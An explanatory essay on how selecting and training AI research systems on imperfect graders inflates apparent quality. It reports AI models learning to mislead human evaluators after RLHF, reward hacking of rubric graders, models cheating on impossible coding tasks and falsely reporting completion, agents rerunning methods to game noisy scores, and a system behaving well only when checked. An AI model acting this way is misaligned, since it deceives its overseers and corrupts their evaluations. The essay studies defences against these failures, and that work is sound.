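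With r = 0.5, that is 1.25, roughly the quality of the 11th-best report. With r = 0.25, it is 0.63, roughly the quality of the 26th-best.

| Number of reports | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality if r = 0.5 | Expected quality if r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.81 |

Even the weaker grader is worth using, because a report picked at random has an expected quality of 0. But the winning report's score overstates its quality, and the gap grows with the number of drafts.

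These correlations are realistic. The ScholarQA-CS2 grader had a Kendall correlation of 0.25 with annotators' preferences between individual reports, which corresponds to an r of about 0.4 if scores are normally distributed. Its correlation with true quality could be higher, because the annotators were inconsistent, or lower, because they and the grader may have made the same mistakes.

### When a few errors are very large

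The calculation assumes that very large grading errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that 2% of reports have a layout that is unrelated to quality but makes them outscore every report without it, and that r is otherwise 0.5. The chance that at least one report has the layout is 18% among ten reports and 87% among 100. The winner's expected quality is about 0.63 with ten reports and only 0.40 with 100, so the foundation would do better to generate fewer.

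A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If grading errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent report. With enough drafts, the one that scores highest may be hardly better than average.

### Training on human approval

Training can do more damage than selection because it changes what the model writes next. A developer scores many outputs, adjusts the model to make the high-scoring kinds more likely, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. If a flaw raises the score, it can spread from 2% of reports to nearly all of them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

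Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model using scores from people or from a second model that predicts what people would approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes mistakes harder to spot. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

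| Task | Change in approval after training | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. They also wrote harder-to-read programs that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work.

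A later check of the code weakens these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. When they fixed both problems and used a newer model in one of the three setups, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and accept that training on approval can in principle teach models to mislead.

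The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about well-run training on questions whose answers are in the text. They may be more relevant to the foundation's question. The passages were missing from the experiment by mistake, but nobody can give a model or its grader the result of A's large trial, because there is no result yet. If training rewards forecasts of such trials for sounding right, it also does so without the information needed to check them.

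### Training on rubrics

Developers now also train models on rubric scores. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained a deep research system this way, using a language model to judge how well each report met each criterion. Lv and colleagues did the same with their learned rubrics, which led to higher scores on DeepResearch Bench than general rubrics or rubrics written by GPT-5. The higher scores are weak evidence of better reasoning, because scores on this benchmark had barely changed when the DREAM team planted flaws in reports.

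Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate test questions. For the main medical model, both graders' scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On the scientific questions, Claude's score fell by more than 20 points from its peak. If GPT-4o-mini were too generous by a constant amount, its scores would be higher throughout, but they would not rise while Claude's fell.

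A stronger grader gives less undeserved credit, but it still gives some. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared GPT-4o-mini with a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against a panel of three leading models. At each check, they looked at the criteria the grader had newly begun to mark as met. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The graders typically accepted an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or gave credit for being on roughly the right topic.

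Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare the medical model before and after training with the stronger grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The judges without a rubric were also language models, so people might have disagreed with them, especially about length.

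The likely cause is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a report on heart drugs should mention than to list every way it could mislead. Training a system on such a list encourages longer reports with more claims, some of them false.

Rubric training can also produce work that experts prefer. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. In a study that took 225 hours, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of research goals. Goel and colleagues had to limit the plans' length after early versions grew much longer. Their grader also checked each part of a plan for general faults, such as vagueness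 and overlooked flaws. These checks may have prevented some of the damage that Mahmoud and colleagues found. But nobody carried out the plans, and reviewers' scores for research ideas barely predicted how those ideas performed in experiments.

### Why reviewers may miss errors in AI-written research

Bowkis and colleagues apply these concerns to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Some developers hope that AI agents will do most of this research and help estimate whether the next, more capable system is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the resulting safety assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. They give five reasons why reviewers may find the errors harder to catch than errors in human research.

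Optimising reports to score well in review can make the reports more accurate but the reviews less useful. Suppose a batch of reports contains 50 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. If training removes the errors that reviewers catch, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain. The reports have half as many errors, but reviewers now catch 18% of those that remain, down from 50%. The danger is that people continue to trust the reviews as much as before.

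AI agents may also make unfamiliar mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which would let the AI system under test know that it is being tested for scheming. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Agents with the same weights and training data may make the same errors, and agents can produce so much work that reviewers have to rush. Some research may also rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

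Most of this is argument rather than measurement, though Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes misreport their work, but they include only cases that evaluators noticed, and the errors that reviewers miss are much harder to count.

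Research fields often correct their mistakes when new experiments contradict old results. Bowkis and colleagues do not expect this to protect people from a bad safety assessment, because a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. A mistake by the foundation would do less harm. If A fails, the foundation loses its money and several years, but it will at least learn of the mistake from the trial.

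### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is careful, just as five studies of A can all mislead if they measured the same blood marker. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all suggest a system is safe but depend on one theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory has a 5% chance of being false, there is at least a 5% chance that all ten papers mislead, and ten more papers with the same assumption would not lower it.

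Such dependencies are hard to find because comparing papers two at a time may not reveal them. For example, the results of two fair coin tosses and whether they match are three facts that are independent in pairs, yet any two of them determine the third. Asking an agent to pick out a few key papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but the conclusion then depends on which papers it picks.

### Can people still catch the important errors?

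Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. Leike also expects people to keep reviewing the important results for some time after AI does most of the work, so they could notice errors that the models share and change the models' instructions. Leike (2026) adds in *Alignment is not solved* that people will be able to read the work of a roughly human-level AI researcher, and suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times.

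Replication helps correct for luck, but not for errors that recur every time. If the foundation picks the highest-scoring of 100 reports because of random variation in the grading, regrading will probably lower its score. But if the grader always overrates the report's layout, the new grades will be just as wrong. Similarly, a system that relies on the blood marker may recommend A in all 20 repeats, even if the marker is misleading.

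Human reviewers can correct that kind of error only if they recognise it, and the experts in the DeepFact study corrected none of the mistakes they shared with the AI checker. Leike's reply is strongest where reviewers can test a result themselves, and weakest for judgements such as "the evidence as a whole favours A". Leike acknowledges that researchers at Anthropic have made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria.

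### Choosing problems that have a score

Another response is to give automated researchers problems with measurable results. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes work at Anthropic that did this for ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods for a small language model, trying them, and comparing scores on three to five benchmarks.

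The team kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. On all ten problems, the method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks also improved the score on the hidden one. Most of the gains also appeared in a separate audit, in which another model invented new situations. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which is good evidence for using several benchmarks.

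The best AI methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven problems the humans attempted. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and each winning AI method was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues warn that taking the highest of so many noisy scores biases the result upwards.

Some agents exploited that noise. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score. The best of ten runs would score, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise above the method's true level. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its problem. But the monitors also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have missed tricks that the model does not recognise as cheating.

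To pass, a method in the study also had to avoid a clear drop on three tests of general ability, but the tests were so small that they could miss drops of 10 points. On the instruction-following test, the winning method scored lower than the original model on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. No single drop was statistically clear, but drops on all ten problems are unlikely to be due to chance.

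Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about hard-to-supervise research, and they state that their results may not extend to such research. The study therefore leaves the hardest part of the objection unanswered. The foundation could use the same approach for some of its work, such as finding every trial of a drug, but it has no benchmark for whether to fund A.

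### Judging the process as well as the report

A reader can also evaluate how a report was produced. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls this process-focused evaluation, as distinct from output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself. To judge whether a string theory textbook is reliable, for example, someone can look into the professors' reputations and the peer review, or can try to follow the physics.

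Most judgements combine the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't have invented such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. In the same way, the foundation should give less weight to a rubric score of 90% if the developer trained the system on that rubric.

For AI systems, process-focused evaluation means using a system's behavior on tasks people can check to predict its behavior on tasks they can't. Carlsmith suggests training a model on easy physics problems and testing it on harder ones. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on problems too hard for anyone to check. Researchers can also study a model's internal workings for signs of its goals.

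The foundation's backtest on older drug trials is evidence of this kind. But good results on checkable tasks may not carry over to uncheckable ones, and confirming that they do would require the answers we don't yet have. Carlsmith adds that a system could deliberately behave well whenever people can check its work, which would make all of this evidence misleading.

### Planted errors

The foundation can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in reports. If it plants 20 and the reviewers find 12, they catch about 60%. If they also find six real errors, there were probably about ten, so about four remain.

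The estimate fails if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. In the batch with 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors left after training, reviewers would find about nine. If the foundation had planted only obvious errors, it would see a 90% catch rate and conclude that one real error remained, when there were actually 41.

Similarly, a method for detecting bad programs from a model's internal activity had an AUC of 99% on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. When Wen and colleagues tried a version of it on their own model, which had come to write misleading programs without anyone intending it, the method did little better than chance.

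Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder test, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. They have not yet reported results. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead plants known biases in a grader to study how models learn to exploit them during training.

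### Judges withheld from training

A judge that plays no part in training can show when higher scores have stopped meaning better work. Of the defences discussed here, this one has the best evidence. In Yang and colleagues' main medical experiment, the rising score from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, gave no reason to stop at step 240, but the score from Claude, which was kept out of training, did. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar warning on HealthBench, which they had also kept out of training. When they trained the model with the weak grader, its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450.

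A strong judge can be too expensive to use throughout training. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only at intervals because it cost 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini. They also tried to make the cheap grader harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. On scientific questions, ignoring 50% raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 50% to 57%, but the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

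A withheld judge that uses the same rubric cannot detect what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the loss of factual accuracy only when the panel judged without the rubric. Repeated use also weakens the protection a withheld judge provides, because a developer who keeps choosing the version it scores highest is also selecting for its errors.

### Several models instead of one

Combining graders helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose the foundation averages the scores of four graders, each with a correlation of 0.5 with quality. If their errors are independent, the best-scored of 100 reports has an expected quality of about 1.9, compared with 1.25 for one grader. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the expected quality is only about 1.5, and adding more such graders could not raise it above 1.6.

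Different models may have similar weaknesses. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many grading errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was almost the same. Both models come from OpenAI, so models from other companies might differ more.

Giving copies of one model different starting points is a poor way to keep their work varied. Chen and colleagues gave each agent in a team of five its own human-written idea for making a model resist attempts to bypass its safety training. These teams began with more varied methods than teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and the final results were no better.

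The foundation could commission reports from three companies' systems without showing any system the others' work. If only one recommends B, the foundation should find out why before going with the majority, since that system may have found a study the others missed. If all three recommend A, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because the systems have probably read the same papers about the blood marker.

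### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person or another model decides who is right. This is meant to spare the judge from checking everything, because each side has a reason to point out the other's worst mistake. If one model argued for A, for example, its opponent could attack the report's reliance on the blood marker.

The evidence so far comes mostly from questions with known answers. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers about stories that the judges had not read in full. Those stories contained the answers, but no document contains the result of A's trial.

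Carlsmith doubts that debate would let a large team of untrained people judge new work in string theory, though research at the level of human experts should be easier to judge than superhuman research. Bowkis and colleagues argue more specifically that debate works best when a conclusion follows from a chain of steps, because the judge can then examine the one step in dispute. An argument about ten overlapping studies has no single step to examine. The judge has to decide how much the studies depend on one another and how much weight to give each one, and experts may disagree about both.
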